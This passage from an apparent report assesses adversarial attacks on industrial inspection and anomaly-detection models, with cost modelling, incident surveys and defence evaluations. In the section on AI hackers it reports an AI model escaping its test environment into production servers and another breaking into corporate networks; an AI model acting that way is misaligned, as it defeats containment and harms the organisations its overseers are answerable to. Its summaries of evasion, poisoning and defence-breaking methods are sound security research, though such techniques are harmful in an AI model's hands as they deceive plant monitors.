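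The autoencoder does better on this question than the three detectors that failed, because it flagged partial replay, which required learning how some of the sensors move together. Testing for this ability matters more than deciding whether to call it "physics". A person looking at the screen would spot most of these signals at once, and a vendor could run the same three tests in an afternoon.

### Adding a rule checker

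Many plants also have simple rules in their PLCs. In SWaT, a water-treatment testbed at the same university, one rule requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after a tank's level falls to 500 mm. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked such rules together with a recurrent network that predicts the next readings. They had white-box access to the network but could learn only whether the rules accepted the data. They computed the perturbation with a gradient step similar to FGSM. Because valves and pumps have only a few possible states, they then searched by trial and error for a combination that the rules would accept.

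| Change to the SWaT data | Accuracy | Share of alarms that were real | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sensors by 1% | 52% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Sensors by 10% | 49% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 29% | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 |

For an intruder who wants to hide something, low recall matters more than low accuracy. With the valves and pumps included, accuracy collapsed because the detector raised so many false alarms, but it still flagged 84% of the time steps under attack. The smallest change gave the lowest recall, so it hid the most. Jia and colleagues also recalculated which time steps counted as attacks after each change, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

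Constant false alarms could still help an intruder, because operators may stop responding to them. But the attack that passed the rules is better evidence that an attacker can discredit the detector than that an attacker can hide a disturbed process.

The rules caught 88% of the altered data before the extra search, and one rule about two pumps accounted for 71% of those detections. Such rules require few resources, and an attacker who cannot read them has to guess how to avoid them.

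As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell altered readings from original ones. Both were nearly perfect on the kind of perturbation they had trained on, but a neural network trained on 10% changes to the SWaT sensors did no better than chance on 1% changes. The researchers concluded that a defence is hard to design without knowing the attack. Their results are more hopeful than that, because a random forest (a set of decision trees) trained on the 1% changes recognised all four kinds of perturbation at least 99% of the time on both SWaT and WADI. However, nobody tried to fool the forest, and a perturbation that always moves sensors by exactly 1% may be unusually easy to recognise.

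### Newer detectors, and their training data

More recent detectors use graph neural networks, which predict each sensor's readings from those of related sensors, so an attacker can influence the prediction for a well-protected sensor without touching it. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, altered the readings of five other sensors by up to 10% of their range. The attacker knew which sensors the model linked and could query it to train a surrogate model. On SWaT, the F1 scores of two such detectors fell from 0.85 to 0.38 and from 0.88 to 0.44. Putting random values into five randomly chosen sensors lowered the scores only to 0.57 and 0.80, although this could change the readings by much more.

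The scores combine hidden attacks with false alarms, as in Jia and colleagues' paper. The attack also assumes that sensors send their readings in batches, which lets the intruder hold some back until the others arrive. This is plausible for battery-powered wireless sensors but less so for instruments wired to a PLC.

An attacker may not need to change any values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that alters only the arrival times of messages at a detector that monitors network traffic. It contrasts this with earlier work by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on SWaT by falsifying readings from an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

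Larger models have not solved the problem. *Baiting AI* (2026) reports that an attacker who timed each action to resemble normal operation evaded several deep detectors, including a transformer. Adversarial training improved the detectors' scores by only about 5% to 8% in most cases. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues report that a model trained on JSMA perturbations was 95% accurate on SWaT attacks it had not seen, but those attacks were not concealed. About 88% of the SWaT test recordings are also normal, so a model that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate on data with that mix.

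An attacker can also poison a detector that a plant retrains on its own data. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that an intruder who controlled one sensor could gradually shift its readings until the retrained detector classified a planned attack as normal. A lower alarm threshold and longer windows made this harder.

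Attacks left in the training data through carelessness may be enough to weaken a detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added recorded attacks to the SWaT training data as if they were normal, without optimising them. Adding an amount equal to 1% of the normal data cut the F1 score of a recurrent autoencoder, the best of 11 detectors on clean data, from 0.88 to 0.44. Principal component analysis, a much older linear method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even at 10%. A plant that cannot be sure its archived data is free of attacks may be better off with the simpler model.

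### Do results from water plants apply to factories?

Most of this evidence comes from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, which are all based on water systems rather than factories. But factories use much the same control equipment, with PLCs that read sensors and drive motors and valves, and a SCADA system that collects the data. In both settings, industrial protocols often carry readings without authentication, as a later section discusses. An intruder between the PLC and the SCADA system would be in much the same position in a factory as in a waterworks.

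The processes differ more. Kravchik and colleagues point out that each control system is tailored to its own process, so an attack that succeeds on one plant can't simply be reused on another. Water systems change slowly, and their readings are closely linked because a tank's level has to match what flows in and out. Refineries and chemical plants have similar links between flows, temperatures and pressures, so the results probably apply best there. The detector in the first row of the crude-signal table originally did well on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, but Erba and Tippenhauer attacked it only on water data.

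An assembly line is a worse match. Its robots and presses work in short cycles, and some of their control loops may be too fast for a calculation that takes 5 milliseconds. Its sensors may also depend less on one another, which would make it easier to keep false readings consistent. An intruder can take over a pumping station kilometres from the nearest engineer, but most factory equipment sits inside one fence, where people walk past it. Those people can also see, hear or measure what comes off the line, whatever the SCADA screen shows.

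A waterworks does roughly the same thing every day, but a factory that switches between products has several kinds of normal operation. This may be the biggest difference between the two. The factory's detector needs either a looser threshold, which makes a disturbance easier to hide, or frequent retraining, which gives an intruder more chances to poison the training data.

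## What could an attack cost a manufacturer, and how likely is it?

An attack that makes an inspection model accept bad parts would usually cost the manufacturer more than one that makes it reject good parts, because people take longer to notice it. Neither attack is likely at an ordinary factory. Published searches of incident records have found no confirmed case of an adversarial example used against a factory, and most criminals have easier ways to make money from attacking a factory. The people with the most reason to try are those who need the harm to stay hidden, such as a saboteur or a supplier with a bad batch to sell.

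### Four kinds of harm

A false accept lets a defective part reach a customer. A cosmetic flaw will probably lead to a complaint at worst. A faulty brake part could injure someone, and the manufacturer may then face a recall and claims for compensation.

A false reject costs less per part, because the plant scraps, reworks or re-inspects something that was fine. Many false rejects can leave the next stage of production short of parts. Amos adds related losses from a robot dropping a product and from a safety gate shutting and halting the line.

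When a model misses a fault in a machine, the plant pays for a breakdown instead of a planned repair. Replacing a compressor that supplies the whole site costs much more than replacing a small fan motor, and in a chemical plant an undetected fault could cause a fire or a leak.

The fourth kind of harm is lost trust. After an attack, managers may switch the model off until they understand what happened, and people then have to do its work.

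### One week at an imaginary factory

The factory in this illustration makes 1,000,000 parts a year, or about 19,200 a week, and 1% of them are defective. Its inspection model catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. The table compares a normal week with two attacks. The first lowers the catch rate to 30%, and the second makes the model reject 30% of good parts.

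| Parts in one week | Normal | Catch rate falls to 30% | 30% of good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts accepted | 4 | 135 | 4 |
| Good parts rejected | 190 | 190 | 5,700 |
| All rejects | 380 | 250 | 5,900 |
| All parts accepted | 18,850 | 18,980 | 13,330 |

The second attack would be easy to notice, because rejects rise from 2% to 31% of production and workers have to empty the reject bins. If each part costs £5 to make and the plant scraps every reject, the extra 5,500 good parts cost about £28,000. If workers instead check all the rejects by hand at 50p each and put the good ones back, this costs about £3,000. The shortage may matter more, because the next stage receives 29% fewer parts and may have to stop.

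The first attack leaves the line running and even raises output slightly. The only sign of it in the plant's own figures is a fall in weekly rejects from about 380 to 250. Chance would typically move that count by only about 20 if the true defect rate were constant, but real defect rates drift, so the drop may not stand out. A production manager may even welcome it. A careful attacker would also cause far fewer errors, which would make the drop smaller.

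### Why the delay matters most

When a customer returns a bad part, the factory doesn't know which other parts are bad. It may have to recall everything it has shipped since the attack began. A rough formula for the cost is

cost ≈ w × (18,980 × r + 131 × h)

Here w is the number of weeks before discovery, r is the cost of recalling one part, and h is the average cost of the harm done by each extra defective part. There are 131 extra defective parts a week (135 minus 4). If r is assumed to be £50, the recall costs £0.95 million after one week, £3.8 million after four and £11.4 million after twelve. The harm costs more than the recall only if h is above about £7,200. A cosmetic flaw would cost far less than this, but a serious injury could raise the average above it.

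The cost of an attack rises sharply once the parts are shipped. If parts spend four weeks in a warehouse and the factory discovers the attack in the third week, it can re-inspect them for 50p each instead of recalling them for £50 each.

Stored photographs could also shrink a recall. If the perturbations were small, inspectors could still find bad parts by looking through the photographs, though they would miss some. At five seconds a photograph, checking the 19,000 parts accepted in one week would take about 26 hours. If each photograph carries a serial number, the factory could then recall a few hundred parts instead of all 19,000. This would not work if an intruder had replaced the photographs with pictures of good parts.

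How long the attack lasts depends partly on how many accepted parts someone examines by hand. During the attack, about 0.7% of accepted parts are defective. An inspector who checks 100 of them has about a 50% chance of finding a defective one each week, while one who checks 500 has a 97% chance.

Switching the model off after discovering an attack can also let more defective parts through. If human inspectors took over and missed 20% to 30% of defects, in line with the error rates given at the start of this report, between 38 and 58 defective parts would get through each week. Within about four weeks, human inspection would have let through as many extra defective parts as the attack did in one week. Unless the factory knows the attack is still going on, it may do better to keep the model running and add more hand checks.

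### Jaguar Land Rover as a yardstick

The best recent measure of what a stopped factory costs comes from a cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) that did not use adversarial examples. Intruders got into JLR's computer systems in late August 2025. The company shut the systems down, and vehicle production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which grades the severity of UK cyber incidents, estimated the loss to the country at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). More than 5,000 organisations lost money, including many of JLR's suppliers and dealers.

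Each week of the stoppage cost JLR's UK plants £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit, or about £640,000 for every hour of the week. The plants would otherwise have built nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, so the loss was about £22,000 for each vehicle not built.

These figures come from a model the Centre ran in October 2025, before production had fully recovered. The model assumes that JLR later makes up some of the lost output by running above normal capacity for three months. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation, puts JLR's own loss at about $350 million, roughly half of what five weeks at £108 million a week would come to. The two figures probably measure different things.

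An adversarial attack would be unlikely to do this much damage. At £50 a part, the imaginary factory would have to ship bad parts unnoticed for more than two years to lose what JLR's UK plants lost in a week. Tripping a safety gate usually stops one line, which staff can restart once they see that nobody is there. Losses on JLR's scale would require either a very large recall or an accident. JLR may have suffered its losses without the intruders ever reaching the machinery. The Centre thought serious damage to operational technology unlikely, because production restarted in early October.

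### Has it ever happened?

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched it for incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients, and found none. They then examined a phishing detector that a security company used daily. In July 2022 the detector gave inconclusive results for about 9,000 web pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers studied a few of the others closely and found that the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

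A second search covers MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) excluded case studies that no other source described in detail and those that relied on human effort alone, then added some well-known research attacks. The resulting eight cases involve malware and spam filters, machine translation, face and voice recognition, web search and a tax office, but no factory. Several are experiments by researchers. The largest theft, of $77 million from the Chinese government, relied on stolen photographs and deepfakes.

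Neither search focused on industry, and the first is nearly four years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a newer study of network intrusion detection, reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to avoid detection. It adds little, though, because it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this.

Anonymous surveys can reveal incidents that companies never publish. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five were evasion attacks: one involved people gaming a job-search system, and two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted were intentional. The remaining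 two were poisoning attacks. In one of them, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

The lack of known industrial cases is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if victims usually recognise attacks and make them public. If each attack has a 10% chance of coming to light, there is still about a 5% chance that 28 attacks would all stay hidden. If the chance is 1%, the same is true of about 300 attacks. The record is therefore good evidence against a large wave of attacks, but it can't rule out a few dozen. The chance of an attack coming to light is probably low for false accepts, because engineers will usually put them down to ordinary model error.

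### Why most attackers would choose something else

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. An attacker normally chooses the easiest way to reach the goal. Someone who has broken into a plant's network can encrypt its servers and demand payment, which works because the victim notices at once. Secretly making a camera accept scratched parts earns a criminal nothing unless someone has paid for it.

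An intruder who wants bad parts accepted can usually overwrite the model's verdict. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, make this point about anyone who controls the server or the communication channel. They allow one exception, an intruder with only partial control who can make slight changes to the data. Such partial control is hard to imagine for a photograph, because an intruder who can change a pixel by two brightness steps can usually change it by 200. It is more plausible for sensors, where an intruder may control one PLC but not the rest of the plant.

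Raff and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model detects cancer where there is none. They point out that changing the patient's record achieves the same result with less effort. They therefore class white-box evasion as impractical for the average company. They consider evasion with less knowledge of the model realistic, though less likely to work. In one study they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

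The sensor experiments described earlier also support Apruzzese and colleagues. Constant readings or plain random noise were often enough for an attack to succeed, so attackers often have little reason to learn gradient-based methods.

Research papers rarely count the attacker's labour. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of them included people's time. Attacks are usually compared by the number of queries they use, but an attack that uses fewer queries can take longer. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the team in third place used 608 and was the first.

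### When would a robust model be worth having?

Raff and colleagues also compare the expected cost of errors in an ordinary model and a robust one. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, and making it robust lowers this by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An error caused by an attack costs cₐ, and any other error costs cₙ. If every attack fools the ordinary model but the robust one makes no more errors under attack than usual, the robust model is cheaper when

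cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

This leaves out the cost of training. If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition becomes p · A > z. In the chemical-plant tests, adversarial training with PGD lowered one network's clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.77, so z is 0.13. For the condition to hold, attacks would have to be more frequent than any plant would tolerate for long, making up over 14% of the sensor windows the network processes.

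If each error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.17%, or one window in 600. One week-long attack every ten years would exceed that. An attacker who chooses the worst moment could well cause errors that expensive. But the ordinary errors would start on the first day, and few plants have reason to expect even one such attack in a decade.

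### Who might still do it

A supplier with a bad batch has the clearest motive. The supplier can't overwrite the verdict on a customer's computer, but it handles every part before the part reaches the customer's camera. The hypothetical chip-layout vendor in Liu and colleagues' study is in a similar position. The supplier would need a physical perturbation, but nobody seems to have shown one that hides a real defect from an inspection model. A dishonest supplier also has simpler options, such as mixing a few bad parts into each delivery and hoping that they pass inspection. A suspicious customer would also have the parts as evidence.

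Insiders can have motives unrelated to money, as the data labellers in the 2022 survey show. An employee with access to the inspection system could lower its sensitivity or change its labels, but either change may leave a record of the account used. An altered image is easier to mistake for an ordinary model error. However, few insiders would know how to make one, whereas poisoning the training data with wrong labels requires no mathematics.

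The attack on JLR may show how a saboteur thinks. *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (The Star, 2026) reports that a loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers. InternetUA's summary adds that the intruders never demanded money and seem to have wanted to do as much economic damage as possible. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that experts also point to the timing and the unusual ransomware. The British government had still not named anyone in late October, according to *росію підозрюють у масштабній кібератаці на Jaguar Land Rover* by the Ukrainian news agency УНН.

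If the investigators are right, these attackers wanted damage rather than money, and they still chose to stop everything at once. That supports Apruzzese and colleagues. But they had been inside JLR's network for months before anyone noticed, which is the kind of access a hidden attack on inspection would need. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, hid their sabotage so that the centrifuges would keep failing without anyone knowing why.

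Raff and colleagues think governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies that supply models to others should take adversarial attacks more seriously than most other organizations. Vendors of inspection systems are in the last group, and an attack developed on one purchased copy of a system might work in many factories.

For a typical factory, the chance of such an attack in any one year is probably well below one in a thousand, but this is a guess because nobody has the data for a proper estimate. At one in a thousand, the expected loss from the £11.4 million recall in the example would be £11,400 a year. The figure could be far higher for a company that makes weapons parts or has a state as an enemy.

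### What practitioners think

None of the main surveys focuses on manufacturers. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations. The closest to a factory was a food processor. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, and the researchers suggested this was because none of the organisations made cars or drones. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

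In the 2022 survey, 17% of respondents rated the chance of an attack on their AI within a year as high or very high, and about half rated it as low or very low. Those who dismissed evasion mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the data or that the attack made no sense for their use. A few doubted that anyone would want to attempt it.

A year later, the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners about access rather than opinions in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. About 25 of them worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion, which requires seeing inside the model, in only 4.1% of cases. They had the access needed for evasion without seeing inside the model in 34.6%.

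Where outsiders could send queries, they were usually limited to fewer than 100 or not limited at all. Most of the black-box attacks that the survey compared need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but Square Attack can succeed with fewer than 100, so the stricter limit offers only partial protection. Nearly half the practitioners also fine-tuned models made by others, which gives an attacker a good starting point for a surrogate model.

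The survey counts only the access that respondents knew about, so it would miss access through a stolen password or a careless contractor. Respondents also rated how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale of 1 to 100. Their answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers could not use them, which probably means the respondents didn't know.

Newer surveys are scarce. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. With so few people and six separate tests, the link with security could easily be due to chance.

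Respondents to vendors' surveys are much more alarmed. Amos cites a 2024 survey by the security company Deep Instinct in which 97% of security leaders worried that adversarial AI would lead to a breach. They were probably thinking of criminals who use AI to break into networks, because most security staff wouldn't call fooling an inspection camera a breach.

### What AI hackers change

*新一代AI驅動攻擊浮現 製造業資安面臨嚴峻挑戰* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Manufacturing.net report, describes several cases from 2026 in which AI models broke into company networks without a person directing each step. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and entered the production servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini got into three corporate networks, partly by guessing passwords. According to the article, small manufacturers and those with old systems are the most exposed because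 they have little money for security. Gaus and Houdaigui (2026) also warn manufacturers in *Securing The Connected Factory In The Age Of Frontier AI* that AI-driven threats are accelerating.

As break-ins become easier, attacks of every kind should increase. Most of the increase will probably be ransomware and theft, since easier access also makes it easier to encrypt servers or overwrite an inspection verdict. White-box attacks also become more realistic, because the network an AI agent enters may hold the inspection model and years of labelled photographs.

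AI may have a bigger effect on the labour an attack takes, which Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from research papers. Until now, an attacker who wanted to mislead a particular plant's models needed someone who understood both machine learning and the plant's process. An AI agent that can read the plant's manuals, train a surrogate model on its archives and write the attack code would do much of that work. This could weaken the protection that plants get because they differ from one another. An agent would help a dishonest supplier less, because someone still has to put the pattern on the parts and get it past the customer's camera.

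## Which defences protect the model, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training has worked better than any other defence against attackers who know about it, but it makes models less accurate when nobody is attacking, and its protection is far from complete. The best model in RobustBench's largest ranking misclassifies a quarter of attacked photographs. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for very small changes to the input. Detectors that screen the input are easier to add to an existing inspection station, but most published detectors failed once attackers took them into account, and most of those proposed for factories have not been tested against such attackers.

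### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights, θ, that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write Mądry and colleagues' version of the problem as

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

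Here E is the average over the training images. The training software takes a small batch of images, uses PGD to perturb them against the current weights, and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. It then computes new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones were computed for the previous weights.

Adversarial training is slow. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so a model that normally trains in an hour would take about eleven hours.

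Adversarial training also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking, because it teaches the network to ignore weak clues that would otherwise be useful. Suppose good parts are on average two brightness steps lighter than defective ones. An ordinary network can use this difference, but an attacker who can change brightness by two steps can lighten every defective part by that much. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore the difference.

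No training method can make a model robust to attacks on faint defects. Suppose a scratch is 10 brightness steps darker than the surface around it, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 5 steps. The attacker can lighten the scratch by 5, or darken the same pixels by 5 in a photograph of the unscratched part. The two photographs are then identical, so no model can label both correctly. RobustBench's usual budget for small photographs is 8 steps per pixel, and at that budget no model can be robust for defects with a contrast of 16 steps or less.

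In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in three of the rankings and the average loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary models of exactly the same design.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy of the best model | Robust accuracy of the best model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
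|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR averages come from the 41 and 10 models for which Bunzel found an exact match. Defences have improved since 2018, when an attack by Athalye and colleagues, at almost the same budget, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 47%. But the newest model in these rankings dates from 2024.

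None of these images shows a factory part. An inspection model with two labels and a fixed camera has an easier task, so it might lose less accuracy, though it might lose more if the defects it looks for are faint. One of the networks in the simulated chemical plant lost 13 points, which suggests that the loss can be large on industrial data too.

The protection is also narrow. Training with ε = 2/255 prepares the model only for photographs in which no pixel moved by more than two steps, not for a large change to a few pixels or for a patch. *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between different measures of a change's size, averaged over ten RobustBench models. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude from their survey that each defence suits particular attacks and none covers them all.

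### A guarantee, for small changes

A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer for a given picture. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add different random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Classify every copy, and return the label with the most votes.
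3. From the votes, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often noisy copies get that label.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the answer for every perturbation with an L2 size below R.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ uses the normal distribution (the bell curve) to convert a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.92 becomes 1.4.

The linear classifier from earlier in the report shows why this works. The scratched part has a score of −2.0, and the length of the weight vector is 5. Noise with σ = 0.25 makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. A copy passes as good only if the noise adds more than 2.0, or 1.6 standard deviations, so the classifier labels 94.5% of copies "defective". The formula gives R = 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, which equals the distance to the decision boundary calculated with DeepFool's formula.

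A real system has to estimate p from a sample. If 945 of 1,000 copies get the label "defective", then p is at least 0.92 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.35. Even if all 1,000 copies got that label, the system could not certify a radius above 0.62 at this noise level.

A radius of 0.35 covers a change of 89 brightness steps to one pixel. If the change is spread over all 10,000 pixels, the radius covers less than one step per pixel, so it does not cover the attack with ε = 2/255. In a photograph of a million pixels, it would cover about a tenth of a step per pixel, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states more generally that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see, and that the certificates take a lot of computation.

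More noise gives a larger certified radius but hides the defect. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically moves each pixel by 64 steps, which makes a scratch 10 steps deep hard to find. The size of the defect also limits the certificate. If the scratch covers 200 pixels, its L2 size is 0.55, so the radii for the same part with and without the scratch cannot add up to more than 0.55.

On a production line, the certificate guarantees that if someone altered a photograph by less than R, the original would have received the same label. It does not guarantee that the label is right. It covers a pattern printed on the part, a moved lamp or a scratched lens only if the total change to the pixels is below R. At 99.9% confidence, about 19 certificates a week could also be wrong at the imaginary factory with 19,200 parts a week.

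An attacker who exceeds the certified radius can make the model certify a wrong answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, as a way to break certified defences. Its changes are large in L2 norm but hard to notice. The attack doesn't violate the mathematical guarantee, which covers only changes within the radius.

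### Why so many defences fell

Researchers have repeatedly published defences that stopped every attack they tried, but others broke those defences within a year or two. This usually happened because the first tests used attacks designed for an undefended model instead of adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this to ten methods of detecting attacked images. They added a term to their earlier attack:

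minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · ( g(x + δ) + d(x + δ) )

As before, g stays high until the model gives the wrong label. The new term, d, stays high while the detector raises an alarm. The search therefore looks for one small change that makes the model give the wrong label without setting off the detector.

Two of the ten detectors were networks trained to recognise attacked images. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them, but an attacker who took them into account succeeded every time with perturbations only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, even against an unaware attacker, they could catch 70% of attacked images only by also flagging 40% of normal ones. The detector that was hardest to evade ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and checked whether the outputs disagreed. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make perturbations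 five times as large, but people still could not see them.

Other defences only mask the gradient, as defensive distillation did. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking, of which they broke six completely and one partly. The masking came from steps with no usable gradient, from randomness, or from computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

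Rounding is an example of a step with no usable gradient. A filter g that rounds pixels to a few levels, like the feature squeezing tried on the Philips images, looks like a staircase. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has nothing to follow. But the rounded picture resembles the original, and the attacker can therefore run the real filter when classifying the picture and leave it out when computing the gradient:

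∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, the same method that let the 3D-printed turtle fool a classifier from different angles.

An engineer can check for gradient masking without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs besides a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or random search may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. It is also a warning sign if a larger perturbation budget does no more damage, or if an attack with an unlimited budget ever fails, since it could replace the whole picture. The screening in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients.

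By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences against their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often left a model less robust than adversarial training alone. The extra component can weaken the attack used during training, so the model trains on examples that are too easy.

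Researchers had concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one must be tailored to a particular defence. AI agents have since begun to automate them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code. The language models in that test included Claude Opus 4, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so today's agents would probably break more. A plant can no longer assume that an obscure defence is safe because no expert will bother to attack it.

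### DeSVig

DeSVig, which Li and colleagues designed for networks of factory models, checks whether a picture matches the label a classifier gives it. When a classifier labels a component "capacitor", it sends the picture and the label to a separate controller. A generative network there, trained on the same data as the classifier, draws a new picture of a capacitor. The controller shrinks both pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and marks each pixel as lighter or darker than that picture's average, which gives two strings of 64 bits. If the strings differ too much, the controller reports an attack.

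On handwritten digits, DeSVig raised accuracy from 41% to 98% under a randomised version of FGSM and from 49% to 96% under DeepFool. Li and colleagues call this "certified accuracy", but they measured it against particular attacks and did not prove that it holds against others. Their industrial data consisted of 1,000 pictures of electronic components in eight classes, for which they report speed and cost but no table of accuracy.

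DeSVig added about 2 milliseconds per picture, compared with 20 to 60 milliseconds for other defences. But even without a defence, the digit classifier took 60 milliseconds on its small computer, well over the 5-millisecond limit that Li and colleagues set for real-time industrial use.

The study did not test attacks on DeSVig itself, and in surface inspection an attacker might get past it without attacking it. At 8 by 8 pixels, a scratched part looks the same as a good one, although a capacitor and a diode may look different. If an attack changes "scratched" to "good", the generator draws a good part, the two strings match, and DeSVig reports nothing. Even with components, an attacker could choose a wrong label whose typical picture has a similar pattern of light and dark.

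### SHIELD-PCB

In *SHIELD-PCB* (2024), Ghosh, Roy and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter to protect a model that inspects circuit boards. The model, built at the University of Florida, is a small convolutional network that sorts components such as capacitors, resistors and connectors into 20 classes. They trained it for ten passes through the data, used FGSM to attack the training images, and then trained it on normal and attacked images in turn.

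The filter is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate each item from the rest. Unusual items need fewer splits. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on the network's internal features for clean images, so that it would discard attacked images as outliers before classification.

The paper describes the results as strong, but it does not report accuracy under attack or how many good images the filter discarded. The model's score covers only the images that remained after filtering, so it leaves out every image the filter wrongly removed. In a factory, someone would have to look at the part shown in each of those images.

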